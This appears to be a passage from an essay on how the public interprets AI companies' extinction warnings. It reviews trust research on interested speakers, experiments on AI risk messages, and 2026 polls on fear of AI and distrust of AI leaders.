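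This is close to the Bayesian example, in which a criminal is unlikely to call for stricter policing without a strong reason, so *b* is low. The findings suggest that listeners adjust in the right direction when they can tell what a speaker's interest is. They do not show that people calculate anything, and a celebrity endorsing a shampoo is very different from someone forecasting extinction.

### An honest speaker can still be biased

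A speaker with something to gain may seem biased without seeming dishonest. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) tested whether people separate the two. According to Courthouse News, 169 undergraduates read a fictitious story about aid workers. One worker, Roger, recommended sending aid to a place called Rutu, and some participants learnt that he had worked there before. Science 2.0's *Fake News Or Just Bias Different From Our Own* reports that these participants thought Roger biased even though they also thought him trustworthy, expert and likable. They found his recommendation less credible than other participants did.

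Wallace compared this to a grandmother who says her grandson is the best soccer player around. Listeners don't take her word for it, even though they believe she is sincere.

Coxon and Hubinger both answered the charge of dishonesty, but neither could answer a charge of bias. People who already fear AI may be more likely to join a company that talks about its dangers, and then work with colleagues who share that fear. Their warnings would be honest, but they might give them too readily. In the Bayesian example, *b* would be high whether the false warnings came from salesmanship or sincere conviction.

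Mimikama's *Almost as unbelievable as fake news* reports a further study, then unpublished, in which a biased but honest source gained credibility by changing position, while a dishonest source did not. If that finding holds up, a warning from Gary Marcus that AI could kill everyone would carry unusual weight, because it would reverse his position. Another warning from someone who has always feared extinction would carry less, however sincere.

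### Expertise is not enough

A survey about contaminated land suggests how far AI companies' inside knowledge will lead people to believe their warnings. Eiser, Stafford and colleagues (2009), in *Trust me, I'm a Scientist (Not a Developer)*, asked residents of two English urban regions whom they trusted to tell them about the risk from contaminated land in their neighbourhood. The six sources were independent scientists, the local council, property developers, residents' groups, friends and family, and the local media. Residents also rated how expert, open, accurate and biased each source was, and how much it had their interests at heart.

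Survey respondents trusted scientists most and developers least, but only part of the difference came from the scientists' greater perceived expertise. Respondents also trusted friends, family and residents' groups, despite thinking them relatively inexpert, because they saw them as open and as sharing their interests. Stafford (2016), looking back on the survey, wrote that having residents' interests at heart mattered three to four times as much as expertise. Even people who distrusted the scientists mostly accepted that the scientists knew about pollution, but they doubted that the scientists cared about them.

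*The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance* cites Peters, Covello and McCallum (1997), who found that people's trust in an industry was related to how much concern and care they thought it showed.

An AI company combines the roles of scientist and developer, which the English survey treated separately. Its researchers know the hazard, and its owners profit from building the technology. If the survey's result also holds for AI companies, more evidence of technical expertise would do little to persuade a listener who thinks the company is not on their side. A resignation might change the listener's view of whose interests the speaker serves, though Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, which makes even that case less clear.

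The survey cannot show that shared interests cause trust. The same residents supplied all the ratings, and someone who already liked a source may have rated it highly on everything. But that tendency would not easily explain why people who distrusted scientists still rated them as expert.

### A warning that fits two opposite motives

The criminal in the 1966 experiment had one obvious interest, but an AI company has several that conflict. A warning that its product could kill everyone may frighten customers, invite strict regulation and supply evidence for a future lawsuit. In that case the company is arguing against its interest, much like the criminal. But if the hype reading is right, the company is more like the celebrity in the advertisement, because the warning brings it money and favourable rules.

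Two listeners who disagree only about the company's motive could therefore reach very different conclusions from the same warning. Suppose both first give it a 10% chance of being true. One thinks a false warning would badly hurt the company and moves to 64%, while the other thinks it would benefit the company and moves to 13%. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. This may be one reason the audience in September 2026 was divided between reading warnings as catastrophe and reading them as hype.

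Suppose a listener thinks a company is equally likely to profit or lose from false warnings, and imagine 1,000 situations of each kind. Using the earlier figures, companies that profit from false warnings issue 620 warnings, and companies that lose from them issue 125. In each case, 80 of the warnings are true. Of the 745 warnings in total, 160 are true, so hearing a warning raises the listener's belief in the danger from 10% to about 21%. But 620 of the 745 come from companies that profit, so the listener's belief that the company profits from false warnings also rises, from 50% to about 83%.

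In this example, one warning makes the same person more afraid and more suspicious, because it is some evidence of danger and also evidence that the speaker tends to issue warnings freely. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that the company's motive is unrelated to whether the danger is real. Even so, it shows that a mixed reaction like Wendy Hall's need not come from confusion.

### Whether bad news has an advantage

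Reports of danger may also be easier to believe than reports of safety, whoever delivers them. In the first of three studies in *Better Negative than Positive*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2001) found that participants trusted scientific results showing a health risk more than results showing little risk. This tendency, called negativity bias, would give people who warn about AI an advantage over people who offer reassurance.

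Such a result could have other explanations. A study that finds a danger usually has a definite finding to report, while a study that finds no danger may only have failed to detect one, so people might be favouring definite results over null ones. They might also trust whatever agrees with their existing attitudes, and many people dislike chemicals in food. In *Trust in Risky Messages*, White, Pahl and colleagues (2003) examined such explanations with two experiments on food additives. In the first, with 235 participants, they separated whether a message was positive or negative from whether it reported a definite or a null finding, and also examined prior attitudes.

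If people generally find bad news more credible, extinction warnings would have an advantage with nearly everyone. If its credibility depends on prior attitudes instead, the warnings would gain credibility with people who are already uneasy about AI and lose it with enthusiasts, which would widen the division that Karpf expected. These experiments used scientific results about health, and they did not test whether bad news keeps its advantage when it comes from the company selling the product, where suspicion of a sales pitch works against it.

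### Whether a discounted warning gains force later

Suspicion might also wear off while the message stays in memory. During the Second World War, Hovland and colleagues measured American soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after showing them an army propaganda film. The film appeared to have had more effect after nine weeks, which they called the sleeper effect. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) suggested that this happens because people discount material from an untrustworthy source at first but later separate the content from the source. They can still remember who said it, but the source comes to mind less readily when they think about the subject.

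There is little evidence for it, but this could explain how a public moves from reading AI warnings as hype to reading them as warnings of catastrophe. If it happened with AI, someone could dismiss Coxon's post as hype in September and by Christmas still remember the idea of extinction but be less suspicious of it.

Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, described the sleeper effect as notoriously hard to obtain or replicate. In their own experiments it appeared mostly when people learnt of a reason for doubt after reading the message rather than before. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets from 24 reports and measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. Messages that came with a reason for doubt gained 0.08 in persuasiveness over time, but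 people who had received no message moved by the same amount in the same direction, so on average there was no special gain. Messages with a credible source lost 0.21. The gap between trusted and distrusted messages narrowed mainly because the trusted ones became less persuasive.

The gain was larger, about 0.25, when people were able and motivated to think about the message and learned the reason for doubt afterwards. Some readers of Coxon's post may have met those conditions, if they read it carefully and only later saw it called marketing. Most readers of an essay with Amodei's name at the top would not, because they knew about the company's interest from the first line.

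The size of the sleeper effect also depends on why people doubt a message. When researchers told people that a message was false, its influence later grew by 0.22, compared with 0.02 when they only gave it an untrustworthy source. When they named the source last, the gain was 0.09, but the margin of error ran from −0.03 to 0.21, so there may have been no gain. The hype reading is a doubt about the source, the kind of doubt for which the sleeper effect is weakest.

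Reminding people that a message came from a source they distrust may reduce their agreement with the message. In one pair of data sets from 1953, agreement fell by 0.21 when researchers reminded people of the source just before the later test, and rose by 0.11 when they did not. Both figures have wide margins of error that include zero, so this is weak evidence.

Kumkale and Albarracín also compared people who had read a discounted message with people who had read none. The readers agreed with the message more, by 0.19 at first and by 0.30 at the later test. They had given the message less weight without ignoring it, like the listener who moves from 10% to 13%. Most of the participants were university students, and the later test came an average of 18 days after the message. Warnings from AI companies, by contrast, have been arriving for years, usually with the company's name attached.

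## Experiments with messages about AI

Most research on speakers who have a stake in their message concerns other subjects, such as aid workers, contaminated land and food additives, but several teams have now tested messages about AI. In the best of these studies, researchers choose at random who reads a warning. If readers and non-readers then differ by more than chance would explain, the warning caused the difference. Other researchers question the same people before and after a message. This is easier to arrange, but people may change their answers for other reasons, such as having guessed what the researchers hope to find.

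### Headlines about extinction

Some critics argue that talk of extinction suits technology companies because it distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether it has this effect. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

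Participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

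The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's length. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the increase was 0.31 points, or about 3% of its length. That increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. So the headlines probably raised concern, but only a little.

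The evidence on whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms is mixed. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the 10-point scale, which just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Participants in the third experiment also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that talking about dangers in the distant future does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

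The capability ratings don't show which reading participants adopted. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, which combines the claim that AI is powerful with the claim that it is dangerous. Someone who was more impressed by AI after reading the headlines, but no more afraid of it, could have given a higher rating. Hoes and Gilardi were concerned that the question might also mix up likelihood and impact, so they added separate questions about each. They did not vary who gave the warning.

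A warning can raise concern and still be a poor way to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages on each of 15 screens. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last overall. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes.

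This does not conflict with the headline experiments, because the method only ranks messages against one another. The lowest-ranked message might still worry people more than no message would. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public on AI, suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. The ranking cannot test these explanations, because it would look the same if respondents had taken the extinction messages for hype.

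### Longer readings and a public talk

A longer text might have more effect than a headline, which takes seconds to read. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans packets of articles and questioned them before and after reading. They had 815 participants after excluding people who failed a reading test.

The researchers were mainly interested in another complaint about hype, that describing AI in human terms makes it seem more capable than it is. They edited the same articles about chatbots and recommendation systems into two versions. In one, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Among the 718 people who read these articles, the wording made little or no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes, and the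 evidence on the other was inconclusive. Wording might still matter over years of exposure, but the results from a single reading give little support to the complaint.

Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. They came away with a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Only those two of the 13 outcomes clearly changed, so Hou and colleagues overstate the result when they describe these people's views as highly sensitive to what they read. The evidence favoured little or no change in three other outcomes, including how responsible people held developers for harm. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to an alignment warning.

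The evidence for the two changes is also uneven. Hou and colleagues measured it with Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size, so a small change can have a huge factor if the measurements are consistent enough. Participants answered the same question about society before and after reading. For safety testing, they answered one set of questions before reading and a different set afterwards, and everyone had the two sets in the same order. If the second set tended to get gloomier answers, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever people had read. Hou and colleagues could have checked this against the people who read the neutral packets, but for the Doomsday packet they only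 tested whether the average change differed from zero.

A live event appears to have produced a much larger change. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

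The median makes the change look larger than it was. Respondents chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median is the answer of the middle person, here the 45th of 89. If a few people cross the boundary at 60%, the median can jump by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

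People who had heard a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. The average rise was 3 points among the 32 people who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the group is too small to show a trend. If the pattern is real, a warning may have most of its effect the first time someone hears the argument, and Coxon's post would have affected people new to the subject more than those who had followed it for years.

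The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Roughly half of the approximately 180 attendees are missing from the comparison. Those who answered may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study. Soares was selling a book, not an AI model, so the result is better evidence about warnings from campaigners than from companies.

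### Warnings addressed to experts

AI experts might be harder to persuade than the general public because they have already formed opinions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", then read a randomly chosen passage and rated the statements again.

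One passage was by Stuart Russell, an academic who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Another was by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who predicts very rapid progress. A third was Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies. The baseline was a WIRED article that avoided the subject of extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. The four passages had similar effects, though readers rated Russell's most favourably.

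Field suggests that the experts hold robust worldviews that resist new arguments, but the survey was too small to show whether they do. Only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 for each passage. With groups this small, a simple comparison of two passages would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, roughly a full point on Field's 5-point scale. The headline experiments found an effect about a quarter of that size, so Field could easily have missed a similar one. About 90% of the people Field emailed did not respond, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI safety.

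The survey comes close to comparing an academic with a former employee, but Russell and Aschenbrenner also made different arguments in different styles, so a difference in how experts responded to them would not have shown which name carried more weight. When asked what was wrong with their passage, some experts objected to predicting the future by extending a trend line, and one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". None of the four answers that Field printed accused the writer of trying to sell something. That is a tiny selection, but it fits the idea that people attack an argument if they feel able to judge it, and fall back on the speaker's motives if they cannot.

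### Changing the messenger

To isolate the effect of the speaker, researchers have to keep the message the same and change only who delivers it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) came close to this with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They used two messages, one describing how AI could cut energy use in buildings and the other comparing AI's electricity consumption with that of whole countries. Each message had two nearly identical versions, one citing a scientist or scientific study and the other a news article. A control group read neither message.

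Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5, and the messages changed the rating as follows:

| Message | Citing science | Citing the news |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

People's responses depended heavily on the content of the message and hardly at all on who delivered it. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, but the messenger made a significant difference to only one, how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it. With so many tests, that one result could easily be due to chance.

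The experiment suggests that changing the named source of a message has little effect when the new source has no new motive to mislead. It does not show that the speaker never matters. Neither a scientist nor a newspaper has an obvious reason to mislead people about electricity use, so participants had little cause to discount one more than the other. Both belong in the disinterested row of the table in the earlier Bayesian example.

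Other results from the experiment bear on whether warnings can work as advertising. People who read that AI harms the environment also became more pessimistic about its effect on humanity, by 10.5 points on the same kind of scale, so a warning about one harm can affect views of the whole technology. They expected to use chatbots less in future. Unlike people who read the positive message, they were no more willing than the control group to pay for a subscription. But critics say extinction warnings make AI seem clever, which a message about electricity bills does not do. No one has yet tested whether warning that AI could kill everyone makes people want to buy it.

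Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how people reacted to warnings from company leaders. Engagious, a consultancy, played scripts to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The script from late July 2026 argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because AI company leaders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

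By the second round in August, details of the attack on Hugging Face had come out, and Engagious replaced the three names with an account of the attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the participants now found dangers they had dismissed as fearmongering plausible. If that is right, campaigners would do better to describe something an AI system has done than to quote the people who build such systems.

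The comparison is weak, however. Engagious did not assign people at random, does not give the number of participants, and changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as adding an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. It also removed the executives and added the incident at the same time, so nobody can tell whether the executives' names had put conservatives off or had merely failed to persuade them. Fearmongering is also a different accusation from hype, since people can exaggerate a danger without having anything to sell. A script in favour of AI did badly, partly because participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy.

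In another survey, reported in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed Americans statements about AI by Sam Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen, Pope Leo XIV and others. They left out the names so that opinions of the speakers would not affect the answers. Sixty per cent agreed with the Pope's call for moral discernment among AI's builders, and 32% with Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. Toscano and Stone could easily have measured how much support each name added or took away by showing the names to a random half of the sample.

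One respondent complained in the comments that "AI was a mistake, and the creators of it have said so themselves". This person apparently took the developers' warnings as an admission of error. A single comment cannot show how common that reaction is.

*AI X-risk in the News*, a report on surveys taken before and after people saw media items about AI, suggests that items from trusted outlets raise concern more. In those surveys, concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after an item from The Economist. But the items differed between outlets, so their content may explain the result as well as the outlet's reputation does.

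### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared people's reactions to the same AI warning from a company, a former employee, an academic and a government. None appears to have measured whether people suspected an AI warning was hype. Brodeur and colleagues list trust in technology companies and governments among the subjects for future research. For now, claims about how a suspected sales motive affects people's reactions to an AI warning have to rely on experiments about other subjects.

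The design would not be complicated. Researchers could write one alignment warning and assign people at random to six groups. Five would read it word for word, attributed to:

- the head of an AI company
- the head of the same company, with a note that it is about to sell shares to the public
- a former employee who gave up shares by leaving
- a university researcher
- a government agency

The sixth group would read an article about something else. The most useful comparison would be between the two company groups, because they would differ only in whether people had just read about a reason for the company head to exaggerate. A company head and an academic differ in more than their interests, including expertise and fame.

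Because a warning combines several claims, participants should afterwards rate separately how powerful AI is, how dangerous it is, whether the speaker is sincere and whether the proposed remedy is good. They would also rate how much they trust AI companies to control the technology and how willing they are to pay for AI products. To measure suspicion, researchers should first ask an open question about why the speaker gave the warning, since asking directly about marketing could plant the idea. Because each participant would answer every question, the results would show how many people both fear AI and suspect the speaker.

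If the note about the share sale lowered belief in the danger but not in AI's power, people would be discounting the alarm while keeping the part that helps sell the product. If the warning also made people more willing to pay than the group that read no warning, the critics who call it advertising would have a point about its effect, whatever the speaker intended. If it made them less willing to pay, the company would look more like it was arguing against its own interest.

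Such an experiment would have to be large. On 5-point scales like those in Field's survey, the standard deviation is a little over 1, so the 0.25-point effect of the extinction headlines is roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size requires 394 people per group. If suspicion halved the warning's effect, the difference between the two company groups would be only 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting it would take four times as many people, or 1,576 per group and about 9,500 in all. That is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three experiments.

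Researchers would also need to question the same people again some weeks later. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, Brodeur and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all measured opinions in the same session as the message. A change of a few points may vanish by the following week, or it may grow as people hear the same warning again. At the second interview, researchers could remind half of the participants, chosen at random, of who had given the warning, to see whether suspicion fades faster than fear. If a third of the participants did not return, the experiment would need to start with about 14,200 people.

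## What polls show about fear, sincerity and trust

Until someone runs that experiment, polls are the most direct evidence of how large numbers of people interpret AI warnings. They can measure how many people think the speaker is sincere, but not what a warning caused. Public First, a London polling company, asked 2,064 American adults about the speakers' sincerity in a poll for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, in the week after Coxon's resignation.

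According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of respondents thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) gives the combined total of 63%. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make the leaders' products seem more powerful or important. The rest chose neither answer.

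About twice as many Americans thought the warnings sincere as called them marketing. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded that the sceptics are a loud minority and that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". The first conclusion is fair, but the second goes further than the poll does. Someone can think Amodei sincere but mistaken, and many of the 63% may have feared AI before any company leader mentioned extinction.

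### Fear and distrust in the same person

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

These two figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of adults must hold both views, and as many as 73% could. If fear and distrust were unrelated, about 54% would hold both. If sampling error had made both figures three points too high, the minimum would still be 41%.

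The table shows this range alongside the ranges for other pairs of answers in the two polls. The minimum is zero when the two percentages add up to less than 100.

| Poll | First view | Second view | Fewest who hold both | Most who hold both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Concerned about human survival (73%) | Little or no trust in AI leaders (74%) | 47% | 73% |
| Quinnipiac | Concerned about human survival (73%) | No trust at all (45%) | 18% | 45% |
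| Quinnipiac | Very concerned (38%) | No trust at all (45%) | 0% | 38% |
| Politico | At least a moderate risk (63%) | AI leaders believe their warnings (about 50%) | 13% | 50% |
| Politico | At least a moderate risk (63%) | The warnings are marketing (26%) | 0% | 26% |

The first row is good evidence that many people in the United States both fear AI and distrust the people who make it, which is one meaning of "at once". At least 63% of those who distrust AI leaders are also concerned about human survival. The evidence is weaker for intense feelings, because the totals are consistent with no overlap between people who are very concerned and people who have no trust at all.

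The last row covers people who both fear AI and read the warnings as hype. The totals do not determine how many people hold both views. Everyone who called the warnings marketing could belong to the 37% who did not report at least a moderate risk, which would mean no overlap, or all of them could also fear AI. If the two answers were unrelated, about 16% of adults would hold both views. The actual share may be lower, because people who think a warning is a sales pitch are probably less inclined to believe it.

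Landymore also reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Since 26% called the warnings marketing, at least 4% of adults did so without dismissing the danger. But some of that 4% may have been unsure about the danger, and with a margin of error of 2.2 points on each figure, the true minimum could be close to zero. Politico's pollsters would need to count how many people gave each combination of answers to replace these ranges with a single number.

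The wording of the sincerity question may also hide mixed opinions. Public First offered genuine belief and marketing as alternatives, so someone who thinks that Amodei is honestly frightened and also knows that fear sells had no obvious answer. People seem to attribute mixed motives to AI companies when a question allows it. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of Americans said AI companies were seeking more power for themselves and 71% said they were seeking scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% said both. This suggests that the choice between sincerity and marketing is too narrow for many people, although seeking power isn't the same as inventing a danger.

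### Distrust of what, exactly

Quinnipiac's question about trust does not mention warnings, so the answers mix doubts about AI leaders' honesty with doubts about their fitness to control what they are building.

Across the two September polls, about half of Americans thought the leaders' warnings were sincere, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders. If both polls represent the same public and few people changed their minds between them, at least about 24% hold both views. These people resemble Karpf, who believes what Amodei says but would not put him in charge. Their distrust can hardly mean that they think the warnings are false advertising.

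People who are suspicious of the speaker don't always reject a remedy, either. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Combined with Politico's 26%, this implies that at least 12% of Americans, nearly half of those who take the hype reading, call the warnings marketing and still want the standards. They might want them because they distrust the companies, much as Darren Jones argued that governments should act whether or not the warnings were honest.

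### Who has become more worried

The remaining meaning of "at once" is that the public moves over time from one reading to the other. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of American conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By the latest poll, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives.

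If the warnings had persuaded people by their content alone, conservatives should have become more afraid too, unless they heard far fewer of them. Politics is probably part of the explanation. Axios's annual survey with Harris (2026) found that the companies' reputations have also split along party lines. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by May 2026 the gap was 12 points. Fear of AI and a low opinion of its makers have thus grown in roughly the same part of the electorate. That fits the idea that people who expect the worst of an industry also fear its products, although group trends can't show that the same individuals changed on both.

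Democrats and Republicans differ only modestly in how much risk they see. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and the two groups were equally likely to call destruction almost certain. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Republicans, Democrats and independents were about equally likely to see risks to society, at 84% to 87%. The parties differ more over what to do. 58% of Harris voters supported a pause in development, compared with 44% of Trump voters.

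Broader measures of opinion have changed less among Americans as a whole. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 52% were more concerned than excited. The share was 50% a year earlier, so the difference may be only sampling error. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less positive in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years.

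Those surveys asked about AI in general, and opinion on extinction may have moved separately. The same is true of the only measure taken both before and after the September warnings. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September the share was 53%, and 34% expected more good than harm both times. The warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei do not seem to have made people more pessimistic about AI in everyday life, whatever their effect on views of the distant future. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after a series of warnings, also reported growing worry, but if the rise began before the warnings, it would be little evidence of their effect.

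None of these trends comes from a repeated question about whether the warnings are sincere. There is evidence that some Americans have become more afraid, but none that people who once read the warnings as hype now read them as reports of catastrophe. The liberals who now worry about extinction may never have thought the warnings were marketing.

### How much depends on the wording

Depending on the question, anything from 17% to 73% of Americans can appear to fear the end of humanity.

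| Pollster or source | Date in 2026 | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico | September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| YouGov | March | Very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument | May–June | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
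| Politico | September | "Almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% |

The March figure comes from a YouGov survey about technology in general, and the 27% comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters described by Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The questions set different standards, so the table doesn't show a rise from 27% in early summer to 73% in September. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be concerned about it without calling it likely.

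Verbal labels for risk are also imprecise. Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, and someone who agreed with him exactly might call that risk moderate or significant. The 17% who chose "almost certain" appear far more pessimistic than he is. Some probably are, but others may have meant only that AI will almost certainly become capable of killing everyone, or may have picked the strongest answer to express dislike of AI.

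Fear for human survival is also not always fear of misalignment. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. So at least 25% of adults must be concerned about human survival but more worried about human misuse than about autonomous AI. They may not have accepted an alignment warning at all. But this kind of question understates how many people worry about both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

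People's answers about what to do depend on the options a poll offers. When Public First offered a choice between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Many of those who chose a pause in the first poll would presumably have preferred a slowdown. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. This is consistent with a widespread wish for slower development, but gives little indication of how much slower people want it to be.

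### Opinions formed on the spot

Some respondents will have had no opinion about AI leaders until a pollster asked for one. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented the respondent's interests. 5% said yes, 37% said no, and 54% said they didn't know enough about it. In September 2026, 98% of respondents placed themselves on the scale of trust in AI leaders. The questions differ, and eighteen months of news may have helped people decide, but many of the 98% probably chose a point on the scale because they had no easy way to say "I don't know".

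AI leaders are less familiar to the public than coverage of them suggests. In a January 2026 poll for Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group, 44% of respondents had no opinion of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, compared with 18% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. If a similar share still had no opinion of Altman in September, many of the 74% who distrust AI leaders were judging a type of person rather than someone whose statements they had followed.

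Such answers still have some meaning, because a person who has never heard of Amodei may have a settled view of technology companies and would probably apply it to a warning from one. But that general view is weak evidence of how the person would judge a particular warning from someone who is named, gives an argument and has perhaps resigned.

Opinions formed on the spot also tend to draw on recent news, and the Politico poll began the day after Amodei published his essay. Coxon had just insisted in a widely read post that the warning was no stunt, and Hubinger had backed him up. People may have been unusually willing during those few days to believe that AI leaders mean what they say. Without answers to the same question from August and from after the poll, nobody can tell whether the share who suspected marketing, 26%, was lower than before or has risen since.

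### Fear without priority

Most people who say AI may end the world do not treat it as a leading political issue. In the survey Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain also reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two, an overlap that most of the other polls do not give.

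That leaves about 2% of the sample who did both, or roughly 7% of those who expect extinction. About 4% of the sample put AI in their top two without expecting extinction, which is between 5% and 6% of the voters who do not expect it. Rounding makes both comparisons rough, but voters who think AI will probably wipe out humanity seem hardly more likely than other voters to make it a priority. Puck (2026) found a similarly low share in July, when 4% of voters named AI as the first or second most important issue facing the country.

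One explanation is that many people don't hold the belief very firmly, and would tell a pollster something is "likely" but never plan around it. Another is that they believe it but think both parties are equally unprepared to handle AI, so they have little reason to rank the issue highly when they vote. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI, even though about 8 in 10 consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The polls can't distinguish between these explanations, and both surveys on priorities predate September.

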